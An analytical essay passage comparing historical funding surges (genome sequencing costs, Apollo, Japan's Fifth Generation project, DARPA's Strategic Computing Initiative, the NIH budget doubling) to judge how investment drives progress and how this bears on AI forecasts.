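### The price of a genome since 2001

Since September 2001, NHGRI has tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funds. Its latest figure is for May 2022, and the sequencing company Complete Genomics noted in *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* (2024) that the institute had not updated its cost chart since that year. NHGRI counts labour, chemicals, overheads and machines, spreading the cost of each machine over three years. It leaves out the development of better methods and most of the analysis.

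The price of sequencing a genome fell about 181,000-fold, from $95.3 million to $525. NHGRI plots it against Moore's law, a doubling of computing power every two years, because technologies that keep up with that pace are doing very well. The table splits the record at the points where the trend changed.

| Period | Cost of a genome | Actual fall | Fall at the pace of Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|
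| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.15 million | 13-fold | 8-fold |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.15 million to $7,700 | 920-fold | 4-fold |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,700 to $525 | 15-fold | 39-fold |
| Whole period | $95.3 million to $525 | 181,000-fold | 1,300-fold |

The cost of genome sequencing has fallen faster than Moore's law would predict, but nearly all of that lead comes from 2008 to 2011. Costs fell only a little faster than Moore's law before 2008, and they have fallen more slowly since 2011. Companies have since advertised genomes for under $100, which would restore some of the earlier pace, though such prices usually cover only the chemicals.

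The price of a genome also depends on whether the sequence is finished. At 9 cents a base, a finished human sequence in 2002 would have cost about $270 million, but NHGRI put the cost of a genome that September at about $61 million. The lower figure includes only the cost of producing enough raw data to cover the genome six times, not the slow work of closing gaps and correcting errors.

### Factories and new machines

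Until 2007 the centres used a method that Frederick Sanger had developed in the 1970s. A technician copies a fragment of DNA many times, mixing in some altered bases that stop the copying wherever they land, so the copies end at every possible position. Sorting the copies by length and reading the last base of each gives the sequence.

Each run of this process reads one fragment of 500 to 600 bases, so covering a human genome six times takes more than 30 million runs. Money could buy more machines, robots to prepare the samples, and managers who ran the centres like factories. These produced the 13-fold fall in price to 2007 and much of the improvement during the Human Genome Project. But every fragment still needed its own reaction, which limited how far the price could fall.

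The new machines removed the lower limit on cost. They fix huge numbers of DNA fragments to a surface, copy each one in place, then wash the same chemicals over all of them at once. As each fragment gains a base, a camera records a flash or colour that identifies the base. Because the fragments share each wash, reading more of them adds little to the cost. 454 Life Sciences brought out the first such machine in 2005, and Solexa, which Illumina later bought, followed in 2006. In 2008 Baylor College of Medicine reported that it had used 454's machine to sequence the genome of James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, in two months for less than $1 million, according to *Gene editing in the context of an increasingly complex genome*.

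Most of the new machines read only 75 to 150 bases at a time. Short pieces are harder to put in order, so NHGRI assumes that these machines must cover the genome 30 times instead of six. Between October 2007 and April 2008 the price of raw data fell 26-fold, from $397 to $15 per million bases, but the price of a genome fell only about fivefold.

The new method depended on the old one even more than that. From January 2008, NHGRI's cost figures are for re-sequencing, in which a computer lines up short pieces of DNA sequence against an existing human sequence. The Human Genome Project had produced that sequence with Sanger's method. Without it, sequencing a genome would have needed more data and much harder computing, so some of the fall in cost in 2008 came from the task becoming easier.

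### Whether the money came first

In 2003 NHGRI set a goal of sequencing anyone's genome for less than $1,000, and from 2004 it gave grants to groups trying to build the technology. The first awards totaled about $38 million, less than a tenth of what the US had spent on the genome project in its final year. Within a few years, at least nine companies were competing to build it, according to *Computational Challenges of Personal Genomics*. *The future of sequencing* (Greenleaf and Sidow, 2014) credits NHGRI's strategic investments with seeding much of the progress.

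It is hard to credit the $1,000 genome grants with the break in 2008, because Solexa and 454 had both settled on their approaches before the programme began. Solexa dates from 1998 and grew out of work by the Cambridge chemists Shankar Balasubramanian and David Klenerman, and investors had backed 454 since 2000. The grants may have sped up development of the machines, but they did not pay for the basic ideas.

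Public money probably did more by creating customers. By 2000 a handful of American and British centres were spending heavily on sequencing every year, and any of them would have bought a machine that did it more cheaply. Investors in Solexa or 454 could see that market, and the Human Genome Project had created most of it. If this is right, heavy spending on the old method helped to finance its replacement, although no grant committee planned this. The evidence is circumstantial, since we can't observe how sequencing would have developed without the project.

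After 2011, the price of sequencing fell more slowly than Moore's law, even though hospitals, drug companies and governments were buying far more of it than before. Illumina had come to dominate the market, so the price that centres paid may have fallen more slowly than the cost of making the machines and chemicals. The easiest gains from running reactions in parallel may also have run out.

Forecasters did not predict the collapse in sequencing costs in any useful detail. The 1988 committee wrote that expert opinion was "widely divided" on whether progress would come from scaling up automated prototypes or from revolutionary methods. It noted that little research was going into fundamentally different technologies and thought they deserved serious exploration. This was good advice, but the committee did not predict when such technologies would arrive or what sequencing would cost.

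Extrapolating from past sequencing costs could produce forecasts that were much too slow or much too fast. In October 2007, extending the 2001–2007 trend would have put the $1,000 genome in about 2028, but NHGRI's figure fell below $1,000 around 2019. In October 2011, extending the 2007–2011 trend would have put the one-dollar genome in early 2017. A perfect forecast of public budgets would have corrected neither error, because both came from assuming a steady rate of decline instead of accounting for a change of method. Cotra made a similar mistake when she assumed a fixed rate of algorithmic progress.

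### Cheap genomes and new medicines

The project's supporters had also promised medical benefits. Bruce Alberts, chairman of the 1988 report, told reporters at its release that "even in five to 10 years this project should pay off" by relieving human suffering, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$3-Billion Effort to Map Every Human Gene Sought*. Rechsteiner thought the medical argument specious. Researchers had just used maps to find the genes behind cystic fibrosis and muscular dystrophy, without needing the detailed sequence.

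The search for disease genes did speed up. Scientists knew of fewer than 100 in 1990 and more than 1,400 by 2003. Treatments came much more slowly. Cook-Deegan, writing around 1990, used sickle cell anaemia as the test case. Scientists had known its molecular cause since 1949 but still had no cure. Illness and death from it had fallen severalfold, though, and he thought knowing the mechanism had helped doctors manage it. US regulators approved the first gene therapies for sickle cell anaemia in December 2023. Scientists found the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, and thirty years passed before regulators approved a drug combination that helps most patients.

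The US Food and Drug Administration approved 24 new drugs in 2001 and 37 in 2022. The number varies a lot from year to year, but it has changed far less than the cost of sequencing, which fell 181,000-fold. Cheap sequencing has helped doctors to diagnose rare diseases, test pregnancies and choose cancer drugs. Developing a new medicine still requires working out what a gene does, finding a molecule that acts on it safely and running years of trials, and lower sequencing costs shorten those steps only a little.

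The same gap could open in AI between what is easy to measure and what people want to know. Pretraining loss and benchmark scores are like the cost of a genome, because they respond visibly to funding and are updated regularly. High-level machine intelligence is more like a new medicine, because fast gains on some tasks still leave slower ones, such as physical work. In mathematics, however, AI has already solved famous problems decades before the median survey forecast. So how wrong the experts were about AI, and how much of their error investment explains, will depend heavily on whether progress is measured by test scores, mathematical proofs or physical tasks such as folding laundry.

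## What funding bought in the space race

The genome project's budget grew almost every year until the work was finished. NASA's spending, by contrast, rose eightfold between 1961 and 1966, then fell by more than a quarter by July 1969, when astronauts landed on the Moon. People who made forecasts before the surge in spending mostly expected the landing later than it happened. Those who made them during the surge got the date about right, but they also expected Moon bases and crewed flights to Mars, which have not happened.

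### Eight times the money in five years

The table gives NASA's spending in millions of dollars, without adjusting for inflation.

| Fiscal year | NASA spending | Share of federal spending | Fiscal year | NASA spending | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 401 | 0.4% | 1968 | 4,722 | 2.7% |
| 1961 | 744 | 0.8% | 1969 | 4,251 | 2.3% |
| 1962 | 1,257 | 1.2% | 1970 | 3,752 | 1.9% |
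| 1963 | 2,552 | 2.3% | 1971 | 3,382 | 1.6% |
| 1964 | 4,171 | 3.5% | 1972 | 3,423 | 1.5% |
| 1965 | 5,092 | 4.3% | 1973 | 3,312 | 1.3% |
| 1966 | 5,933 | 4.4% | 1974 | 3,255 | 1.2% |
| 1967 | 5,425 | 3.4% | 1975 | 3,269 | 1.0% |

At the peak, NASA took about three-quarters of one percent of US economic output (GDP). By 1975 it took about 0.2%.

The Apollo Moon programme cost $25.8 billion from 1960 to 1973, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* Adding the robotic Moon probes and Project Gemini, the two-person flights that rehearsed for Apollo, brings the total to $28 billion, nearly three-fifths of everything NASA spent in those years. In 2025 dollars, Apollo cost $309 billion by NASA's price index for aerospace projects. Consumer prices have risen about tenfold since 1966, which would make the cost around $250 billion, so the $189 billion consumer-price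 figure in BGR's *How Much Did NASA's Apollo Program Actually Cost The US?* looks too low.

Casey Dreier, who compiled the Planetary Society's figures, also calculated that the whole lunar effort would have cost $717 billion in 2020 if it had taken the same share of the economy. The US economy has grown by about half in dollar terms since then, so the equivalent now is more than $1 trillion. At their planned rate of capital spending for 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta would together spend that much in about a year and a half, compared with thirteen years for the lunar effort. Some of their money goes abroad or has nothing to do with AI, but the AI boom is clearly a larger surge in spending than Apollo was.

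### Why the money worked so quickly

Engineers already understood the physics of the journey. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the equation that governs rockets:

*speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass at the end)*

A rocket needs to gain about 12.5 kilometres a second to get from the ground onto a path to the Moon, including losses to gravity and air. The exhaust of the Saturn V, Apollo's Moon rocket, averaged roughly 3.6 kilometres a second. From these two speeds, the rocket equation gives a minimum of 32 tonnes on the launch pad for each tonne sent to the Moon. The Saturn V needed about 65, because it also had to lift the tanks and engines that it dropped on the way. NASA's engineers could estimate how big a rocket they needed years before anyone built it. AI researchers have no such equation for human-level AI, so Cotra had to rely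 on anchors that differed by many powers of ten.

The goal was also easy to check. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely by the end of the decade. AI researchers, by contrast, gave dates decades apart for human-level AI depending on whether they were asked about "tasks" or "occupations".

Because NASA had one fixed goal, it could pay for work in parallel. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas built the three stages of the Saturn V rocket at the same time, while Grumman built the lander. NASA also launched all three stages together on the first test, in November 1967, instead of flying each in turn, as was usual. The third Saturn V carried astronauts around the Moon in December 1968. Working this way saves years, but it is wasteful because a change to one part can force changes to the others.

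As a precaution, NASA also spent $907 million on robotic probes, which photographed landing sites and showed that the Moon's surface would bear a spacecraft's weight. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts and stopped crewed flights for more than a year and a half, but NASA still met Kennedy's deadline with five months to spare.

The Planetary Society stresses that spending peaked three years before the landing, when engineers were still solving the hardest problems. Few NASA programmes since have had enough money that early, and most have missed their original schedules.

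Some steps still needed invention, and money helped with some of these much more than others. The Saturn V's first-stage engines tended to shake themselves apart when the burning fuel began to surge, and no theory explained how to stop it. Engineers set off small bombs inside running engines and kept redesigning the plate that sprayed in the fuel until the disturbances died out by themselves, which took about 2,000 full-scale tests. A poorer programme could not have afforded so many tests. AI companies now search for better training methods in a similar way, by running large numbers of experiments.

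The most valuable idea cost almost nothing. John Houbolt, an engineer at a NASA research centre, campaigned for leaving the main spacecraft in orbit around the Moon and sending down only a small lander. NASA adopted the plan in 1962. Because the heavy main craft didn't have to land and take off again, one Saturn V was enough for the mission, and NASA could drop the much larger rocket it had been considering. NASA might have adopted the plan without Houbolt's campaign, since other engineers had studied it, but a bigger budget would not have been the reason.

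### Forecasts before the surge

Some early sceptics of spaceflight considered money. In January 1956 Richard Woolley, Britain's new Astronomer Royal, called space travel "utter bilge" and doubted that "anybody will ever put up enough money" for it. Four years earlier the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun had told readers of *Collier's* magazine that the United States could have a space station within ten to fifteen years for about $4 billion. Both men thought spaceflight depended on spending, but they disagreed about whether anyone would pay.

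The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and the US Congress created NASA the following year. *The next ten years in space, 1959-1969* (1959) collected experts' predictions for the House Select Committee on Astronautics and Space Exploration. Von Braun expected a crewed flight around the Moon within eight to ten years and a landing a few years later. Roy Knutson of North American Aviation, which went on to build the Apollo spacecraft, expected a landing in the early 1970s. NASA spent only $146 million in 1959, and these engineers could not have known that Kennedy would commit the country to a Moon landing. They still missed the date of the landing by only a few years, probably because they assumed the money would come.

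A panel of President Eisenhower's science advisers was more cautious. In its December 1960 report, the panel expected the Apollo programme, as then planned, to send astronauts around the Moon in about 1970, without landing. It thought a landing would have to wait until after 1975 and would cost $26 billion to $38 billion, on top of $8 billion to $9 billion for the earlier flights.

The panel's date was at least six years too late, and its cost estimate was somewhat high, since the whole effort came to $28 billion. The date made sense for the budgets of the time. NASA's long-range plan had its spending rising gradually to $2.5 billion a year during the 1960s. If three-fifths of that had gone to the lunar effort, the share it actually received, NASA would have had $1.5 billion a year, and spending $28 billion would have taken nearly nineteen years, until about 1980. The panel's main mistake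 was underestimating how much the government would be willing to spend. Within months of the report, the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit, and a new president wanted a race that the United States could win.

### Forecasts during the surge

In October 1961, five months after Kennedy's speech, H. H. Koelle of NASA's rocket centre in Alabama forecast a permanent crewed station on the Moon in 1970, a settlement there by 1975 and commercial passenger flights into space by 1975–80. *Wednesday, October 11, 1961* (2011), a blog post, reprints the Associated Press story about his forecast.

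The most systematic forecast of the period was Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), written for the research organisation RAND. They questioned 82 people in six panels, on subjects including space, automation and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. After each round, Gordon and Helmer told the panel how opinion was divided and sometimes why the minority disagreed, and panel members could then revise their answers. This became known as the Delphi method. Half the participants were RAND staff or consultants, and the rest included the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke and William Pickering, who ran the laboratory responsible for many of NASA's robotic probes.

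The table compares the forecasts with what happened.

| Who and when | What they expected | Expected date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Braun, 1959 | Crewed flight around the Moon | 1967–69 | December 1968 |
| Von Braun, 1959 | Moon landing | Early 1970s | July 1969 |
| Science advisers, 1960 | Moon landing | After 1975 | July 1969 |
| Koelle, 1961 | Permanent crewed Moon station | 1970 | Not yet |
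| RAND panel, 1964 | Moon landing | 1968–70 | July 1969 |
| RAND panel, 1964 | Permanent Moon base | By 1984 | Not yet |
| RAND panel, 1964 | Crewed flights past Mars and Venus | By 1984 | Not yet |
| RAND panel, 1964 | Crewed landing on Mars | By 2000 | Not yet |

The space panel agreed closely about anything due within fifteen years. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the "rather firm timetable" that the specialists expected to keep. NASA had a funded schedule for the Moon landing, and the panel in effect repeated it. Mars had no funded schedule, so the panel had to guess how long the money would last. 1964 was a bad time to make that guess because NASA's spending had grown by more than 60% in twelve months.

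People inside NASA also commonly expected more of the same. *From Mercury to Mars*, by NASA engineers Faget and Purser, described Apollo as part of the foundation for crewed flights to other planets. Even in late 1967, after its budget had begun to fall, NASA set up an office to plan further exploration of the Moon. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the Apollo spacecraft, the office's studies included flying vehicles, rovers and a shelter for a lunar base. Of these, only the rovers reached the Moon.

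### What the RAND panels said about crash programmes and thinking machines

Gordon and Helmer also asked how more money would change forecasts, which AI Impacts' surveys did not. Their weapons panel dated each new weapon twice, once assuming that things went on as they were and once assuming a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, the panel expected a crash programme to at least halve the wait. By contrast, the AI researchers whom Baum and colleagues surveyed in 2009 moved their dates by only a few years when they assumed enormous funding. Weapons designers had more reason to expect money to help, because they mostly worked with known principles.

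The weapons panel then gave a single date for each weapon, which meant guessing whether a crash programme would happen. For the typical weapon, precision fell by 30% compared with the dates that assumed no change, so the range of answers was about 40% wider. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the added uncertainty about funding. Nobody can do the same calculation for the AI surveys, because they never separated uncertainty about funding from other uncertainty.

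The automation panel was much too optimistic about machine intelligence. Its final median forecast for when a machine would understand a standard IQ test printed in English and score above 150 was 1990, with the middle half of the answers running from 1984 to 2000. No machine could take such a test in plain English until the language models of the 2020s, so the forecast was at least thirty years early. The experts also expected automatic translating machines to be improving communication around the world by 1984.

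The same study therefore produced a good forecast for the Moon landing and a very poor one for AI. The space specialists had a funded plan and an equation for calculating how big a rocket they needed, while the automation panel had neither. The panel expected AI to progress faster than it did, whereas researchers in 2016 expected mathematics to take AI decades longer than it did.

Some of the six panels' predictions were accurate or too cautious. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a RAND retrospective, Bauman (2020) notes that they foresaw artificial organs and widespread oral contraception. They expected the world's population to reach 8 billion in 2100, about 80 years later than it did.

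### What happened when the money stopped

Apollo's funding ended because the program had met its goals. In 1973 NASA told Congress that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and that it needed no more funds. The last astronauts had left the Moon in December 1972. The last Saturn V flew in 1973, and the last of the smaller Saturn rockets flew in 1975. The United States then launched nobody into space until the first Space Shuttle flight in April 1981. *Visions of Spaceflight* (2020) opens its account of the plans of the 1980s with this gap. NASA did not fly another rocket able to send a crewed spacecraft to the Moon until 2022.

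In Time's *The Moon Next Mars and Beyond*, from the summer of 1969, von Braun said that Americans could land on Mars as early as 1982 if they kept up the same energy and dedication. Vice President Spiro Agnew suggested the end of the century. Time pointed out that Congress was already divided over the cost of Apollo, and that finding the money might be harder than mastering the technology.

If Congress had held NASA's budget at its 1966 level through 1975, adjusted for consumer prices, the agency would have had about $25 billion more to spend in 1966 dollars, roughly the price of another Apollo. That might well have paid for a small Moon base. It is less clear whether it would have paid for a Mars landing, because a return trip takes two to three years and by 1975 nobody had spent more than twelve weeks in space. The RAND panel may have been wrong about Mars even on its own assumptions, but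 the budget cuts alone were enough to make its forecast fail.

Artemis, NASA's current program to return people to the Moon, gives some idea of what a smaller budget buys. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, estimates that Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to its first landing, and projects about $105 billion for Artemis, counting from 2017. Artemis should be cheaper because it can draw on a great deal of knowledge from Apollo and companies are putting their own money into its landers. But it is also slower, having yet to land anyone nine years after 2017, whereas Apollo took just over eight years from Kennedy's speech to a landing.

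### What the spending did for the economy

Supporters of public research often cite Apollo as proof that such spending pays for itself. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, tested this claim for manufacturing. Places that win research contracts may already be growing, so a simple comparison would credit NASA with growth that would have happened anyway. To avoid this, Kantor and Whalley used the rivalry with the Soviet Union to isolate windfall research money. Their data run from 1947 to 1992, according to the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*.

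Kantor and Whalley found that research by NASA's contractors raised output, employment and investment in space-related industries. Workers moved to where the money was, but not enough to make the national effect differ from the local one. The researchers called the overall economic effect "only modest", but their 2023 working paper had called it "meaningful", so the estimate is open to some interpretation. A summary from Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, describes the space race as targeted industrial policy with limited evidence of wider growth.

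Apollo was not meant to make a profit, so a modest economic return did not count as failure. An AI company that gave its investors the same modest return would struggle to raise more money.

### Budget errors in both directions

The science advisers of 1960 underestimated NASA's next budget, and the RAND panel of 1964 overestimated the one after it. In 1966, extending the growth of the previous five years would have put NASA's spending at about $250 billion in 1975, three-quarters of the federal budget. Carey used the same kind of reasoning, with Apollo's share of GDP as one guide, to argue that growth in AI training costs had to slow. But NASA's spending began to fall at 4.4% of the federal budget, far below any such ceiling, because the government no longer wanted what it was paying for.

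An AI forecast made during the present boom could go wrong in the same way. In the invented example from the start, effective compute grew 8.4 times a year, and a target of a million times today's level was 6.5 years away. Suppose instead that spending doubles each year for two more years, then falls by nearly two-thirds, as NASA's had by 1974 after inflation, and stays there. If hardware and algorithms keep improving at the same pace, the wait grows to 9.4 years. If smaller research budgets also slow algorithmic progress from 3 times a year to 1.5, the wait is about 16 years. The delay from a collapse in spending therefore depends heavily on whether funding speeds up algorithmic progress.

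Even the worse of these cases is milder than what happened to spaceflight. When NASA stopped paying for Saturn Vs, factories stopped making them, and the US could no longer send people to the Moon. A trained AI model is a file that costs almost nothing to store, and researchers can keep using published methods even if funding stops. Chips wear out, but a company that stopped buying them could still use the ones it owned for years.

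The source of the money matters too. Apollo depended on one buyer with one goal, and reaching that goal removed the reason to pay. AI companies have no such final goal. Customers pay more as models improve, so success should bring in more investment, whereas for NASA it brought less. The risk for a forecaster is that private investors can leave after a few years of poor returns, even if the research is going well. Congress kept funding Apollo through a fatal fire and several years without a visible payoff because it wanted to beat the Soviet Union and did not need its money back.

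## Funding surges that bought less than expected

Earlier funding booms that ended badly gave forecasters before 2020 their strongest reason to discount the role of investment in AI progress. In the 1980s, Japan and the United States each funded a ten-year programme to build intelligent machines, and neither succeeded. Someone who knew this history could reasonably conclude that machine intelligence required an idea that money could not buy. The people Baum and colleagues surveyed in 2009 were sceptical of massive funding, especially for a few approaches. Both programmes had spent money in roughly that way, betting heavily on machines that reason from written rules.

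### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry had helped build the country's steel, car and electronics industries, and in 1982 it turned to computers. Engineers at the time counted four generations of computer, based in turn on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. The ministry wanted a fifth that would use huge numbers of processors working together and reason with large stores of knowledge. The hope of machine translation was a large part of the motive, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the rival American programme.

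The project's engineers chose logic programming as the foundation, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer answers a question by searching for a proof. For example, from the fact that Kyoto is in Japan and the rule that anyone who lives in a city lives in its country, the computer can prove that a resident of Kyoto lives in Japan.

The planners' main target was 100 million to 1 billion logical steps per second, up from about 100,000 on a workstation of the early 1980s. Chips that doubled in speed every two years would have given a 32-fold gain in ten years, so the remaining 30- to 300-fold gain had to come from dividing the work among many processors.

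By the time the project ended in 1994, it had cost a little under ¥57 billion, or about $320 million. IBM spent nearly five times as much on research in 1982 alone, and the project's annual cost never reached 1% of the Japanese electronics industry's research spending.

The engineers built five parallel computers, a language for programming them, and software that included a theorem prover and a program that reasoned about legal cases. They also trained a generation of Japanese researchers. But the machines had no commercial success, partly because of a flaw in the plan. When an ordinary logic program reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another rule. This is hard to coordinate when many processors are working at once, so the project's languages made each process commit to one rule that fitted and discard the others. Programs could then run in parallel, but they could miss answers that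 followed from their own rules, which removed much of the reason for using logic.

Ordinary workstations also improved so quickly that they kept overtaking the project's specialised machines. Even a machine that reached the target speed would have needed useful facts and rules to reason from, which extra speed could not supply.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The Japanese announcement alarmed Congress, which helped Robert Kahn, who ran computing research at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Kahn thought that chips, parallel computers and AI software were ready for rapid progress. He expected better chips to make computers faster, faster computers to run better AI software, and better software to make useful military machines possible. The Strategic Computing Initiative spent just over $1 billion on this plan between 1983 and 1993. DARPA commissioned Roland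 and Shiman's history of the initiative and then withdrew its support, so the book is fairly independent, though the historians never got full access to the agency's records.

DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted products to show Congress and the armed forces. The army would get a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle, the air force an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and the navy a system for planning battles. DARPA wanted the vehicle to find its own route across 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour.

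The planners estimated that the vehicle needed an expert system (a program that imitates a specialist by applying if-then rules) with about 6,500 rules, able to apply 7,000 of them a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The vehicle's vision system would need to carry out 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when computers of the day managed 30 to 40 million.

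The money arrived more slowly than planned. DARPA had expected to spend $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in each year after that. It spent $68 million in 1985, had $104 million available in 1986 after Congress cut the federal budget, and never got more than $132 million in a year.

### Where the billion dollars went

The funding largely produced the hardware it was meant to. DARPA supported the Connection Machine, a computer that the start-up Thinking Machines built with thousands of simple processors, and showed that such designs could do useful work. It also ran the MOSIS service, which made chips from designs that university researchers sent in electronically. MOSIS handled 1,880 projects at its peak in 1989, according to *ARPA and SCI*, an essay on Roland and Shiman's book. Customers outside government showed less interest in the new computers. About 90% of Thinking Machines' parallel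 computers went to federal agencies or defence contractors, John Alic notes in *Computer technology*, a 2003 review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

The expert systems were the greatest disappointment. DARPA paid two young companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build general-purpose systems that any user could fill with knowledge about a particular subject. Neither succeeded, and both went back to building custom systems for individual clients.

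DARPA eventually wanted 30,000 rules in one set of systems, and making so many rules work together was a harder problem than paying people to write them. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, took twenty person-years to produce 475 rules, or about 24 per person per year. At that rate, 30,000 rules would have taken about 1,260 person-years. At $100,000 a year for each person, that is $126 million, an eighth of the programme's budget, so the cost of writing rules doesn't explain this failure. Frederick Hayes-Roth, Teknowledge's chief scientist, wrote in 1992 that the field still had no theory of how to enlarge a rule-based system and keep its behaviour intelligible.

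The vehicle made progress but fell far short of its targets. In May 1985 it followed a kilometre of paved road in just under 18 minutes, slower than walking pace. By November 1987 it averaged 14 kilometres an hour and could steer around plastic dustbins. But its vision system performed inconsistently from day to day. Shadows disrupted it, as did low autumn sun glinting off pebbles in the tarmac. The engineers tried several road-following methods. One worked only on flat ground, another failed on curves, and one that handled both was too slow for the vehicle's computers. DARPA cancelled the vehicle in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase.

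Speech recognition met its goals, although DARPA had stopped funding it in 1976 for lack of progress. Researchers broke English into 49 sounds and used statistics from recorded speech to estimate which sound a signal represented. They used similar statistics about word order to choose between words that sound alike, such as "right" and "write" after "turn". By the end of the programme, systems could recognise 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker. Roland and Shiman credit much of this success to faster computers, which helped computer vision least.

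There were practical successes too. A planning system for the US Pacific Fleet took ninety minutes to do work that had taken staff fifteen hours. DART, a later logistics system, supposedly saved enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything the programme had spent on AI. DARPA's own director made an even bolder version of this claim, which is a reason for some caution.

### Bad management or a bad method

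Roland and Shiman blame the programme's overall failure on a lack of connection between its parts. Software research rarely reached the vehicles and planning tools that needed it, the programme's leaders kept leaving, and its management scheme changed repeatedly, with at least eight in ten years. *ARPA and SCI* puts much less weight on the managers. It argues that expert systems, robots and some new chip materials failed because they were too hard or needed computing power that did not exist, and that better managers would not have changed that.

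The second explanation fits the evidence better. Speech recognition and expert systems had the same funding agency and went through the same budget cuts and staff turnover, yet only speech recognition improved with computing power. The computers DARPA had hoped for eventually arrived, and far faster ones followed, but nobody has produced a general intelligence by running a large set of handwritten rules on them.

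Roland and Shiman come close to this view. They contrast Strategic Computing with Apollo, whose engineers had all the components in hand or within reach and mainly had to make them work together. Some of the components for Strategic Computing still had to be invented.

Strategic Computing also discounted neural networks, the method that later worked. A later military robotics programme paid Carnegie Mellon University, one of DARPA's contractors, for a new vehicle that used them, and it reached 62 miles an hour on the highway. A highway is much easier than open country, but the result suggests that the 1980s programmes tested the effect of funding on the wrong kind of AI.

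Kahn and his colleagues had also been confident that their methods were ready to scale, which gave sceptics in 2018 a good reason to doubt the same claim about neural networks. But the claim about neural networks had better evidence behind it. DARPA's planners specified how many rules and instructions per second they wanted without having measured how those quantities affected what a machine could do. By 2017, Baidu researchers had measured how a network's errors fell as its training data grew, in several fields.

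### Half a century without a test of scale

The earlier booms could reveal little about spending, as OpenAI's record of training compute from 1959 to 2012 helps to show. Compute doubled every two years, in step with Moore's law, and grew about 95-million-fold over those 53 years. At the 3.6-fold yearly growth Epoch AI measured more recently, the same increase would take about 14 years.

If computation grew only as fast as chips improved, researchers were spending about the same amount on each training run in 2012 as they had half a century earlier. No one had tried spending a thousand times more, so the period doesn't show what would have happened. OpenAI suggests that spending didn't rise probably because researchers could use only so much computation and were unwilling to spend more on it.

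Another reason is probably the kind of AI that attracted money in the 1980s. Expert systems followed rules that people wrote by hand, so they had no training runs, and a boom in them could not appear in a record of training compute. The large parallel computers that DARPA paid for were mostly used for scientific computing, such as simulation.

OpenAI aimed only to get its estimates of the computation used in older AI results right to within a factor of ten, so a boom that gave researchers three times as much computation for a few years would be hard to see. Moravec was more pessimistic and thought the computing power available to a typical AI program hardly grew from 1960 to 1990. But he was describing the speed of the machines, while OpenAI was counting the total computation used in selected results. Both accounts imply that researchers did not use funding booms to buy much larger experiments.

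The AI winters were good evidence that investors and governments lose patience, but weak evidence about whether a much larger training run would produce a much better system.

### When money arrives faster than people

Medical research gives a different reason to expect less from a funding surge. Between 1998 and 2003, the US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from about $14 billion to $27 billion. According to *Be Careful What You Wish For* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, this brought no obvious surge of excellent work and made some existing problems worse, particularly for early-career scientists. Universities hired many scientists whose salaries depended on winning grants. Congress and the Bush administration then more or less froze the budget, and inflation reduced its real value.

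A freeze hurts so much because part of the money for new grants comes from budget growth. Suppose every grant lasts four years and the budget has been growing by 15% a year. About 30% of each year's budget then goes to new grants. If the budget stops growing, the only money for new grants comes from those that expire. Those were awarded when the budget was much smaller, so the money for new grants falls by a third in a single year. Meanwhile, the boom has increased the number of applicants.

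Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, used the NIH's experience to assess a plan to double other research budgets over ten years. They argued that rapid increases are substantially less effective than steady, long-term ones, according to a summary by SSTI, a non-profit that follows science policy. This seems right for a field that depends on people, but the NIH case is not a strong test of what money can buy, because there is no agreed measure of medical research output and the benefits can take decades to appear.

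The economist Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, identified a more general problem. Most research spending pays salaries, and the number of scientists rises only slowly when pay goes up, partly because training takes years. Much of the extra money therefore goes into higher pay for the scientists who are already working. If a budget pays only for staff, then for small changes:

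*growth in staff = growth in budget × e ÷ (1 + e)*

Here *e* is the elasticity of supply, the percentage rise in the number of scientists when their pay rises by 1%. If *e* is 0.5, a 10% budget increase buys about 3.3% more scientists, and the rest goes into higher pay. If *e* is 2, it buys about 6.7% more.

Goolsbee found in US wage data that federal research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely tied to defence. Private companies then had to pay more for the same people, so government funding crowded out some of their research. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30% to 50% too high.

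This applies only partly to AI. Epoch AI estimates that staff account for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a frontier model. If a quarter to a third of the staff budget went to higher pay, that would absorb roughly 7% to 16% of a company's total spending. Most of the remaining development cost is hardware, and factories can make more chips faster than universities can train more researchers, though chipmakers can also raise prices when supply is short.

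### Four conditions

Four conditions seem to separate the funding surges that worked from the ones that disappointed. The method must improve with scale, funders need a clear measure of success, the supply of inputs must be able to grow, and the results must attract more money, or the surge ends.

| Surge | Method improves with scale | Clear measure of success | Inputs can grow | Results attract more money |
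|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome sequencing | Yes | Yes, cost and accuracy | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo | Yes, for rockets | Yes, a safe return from the Moon | Yes | No |
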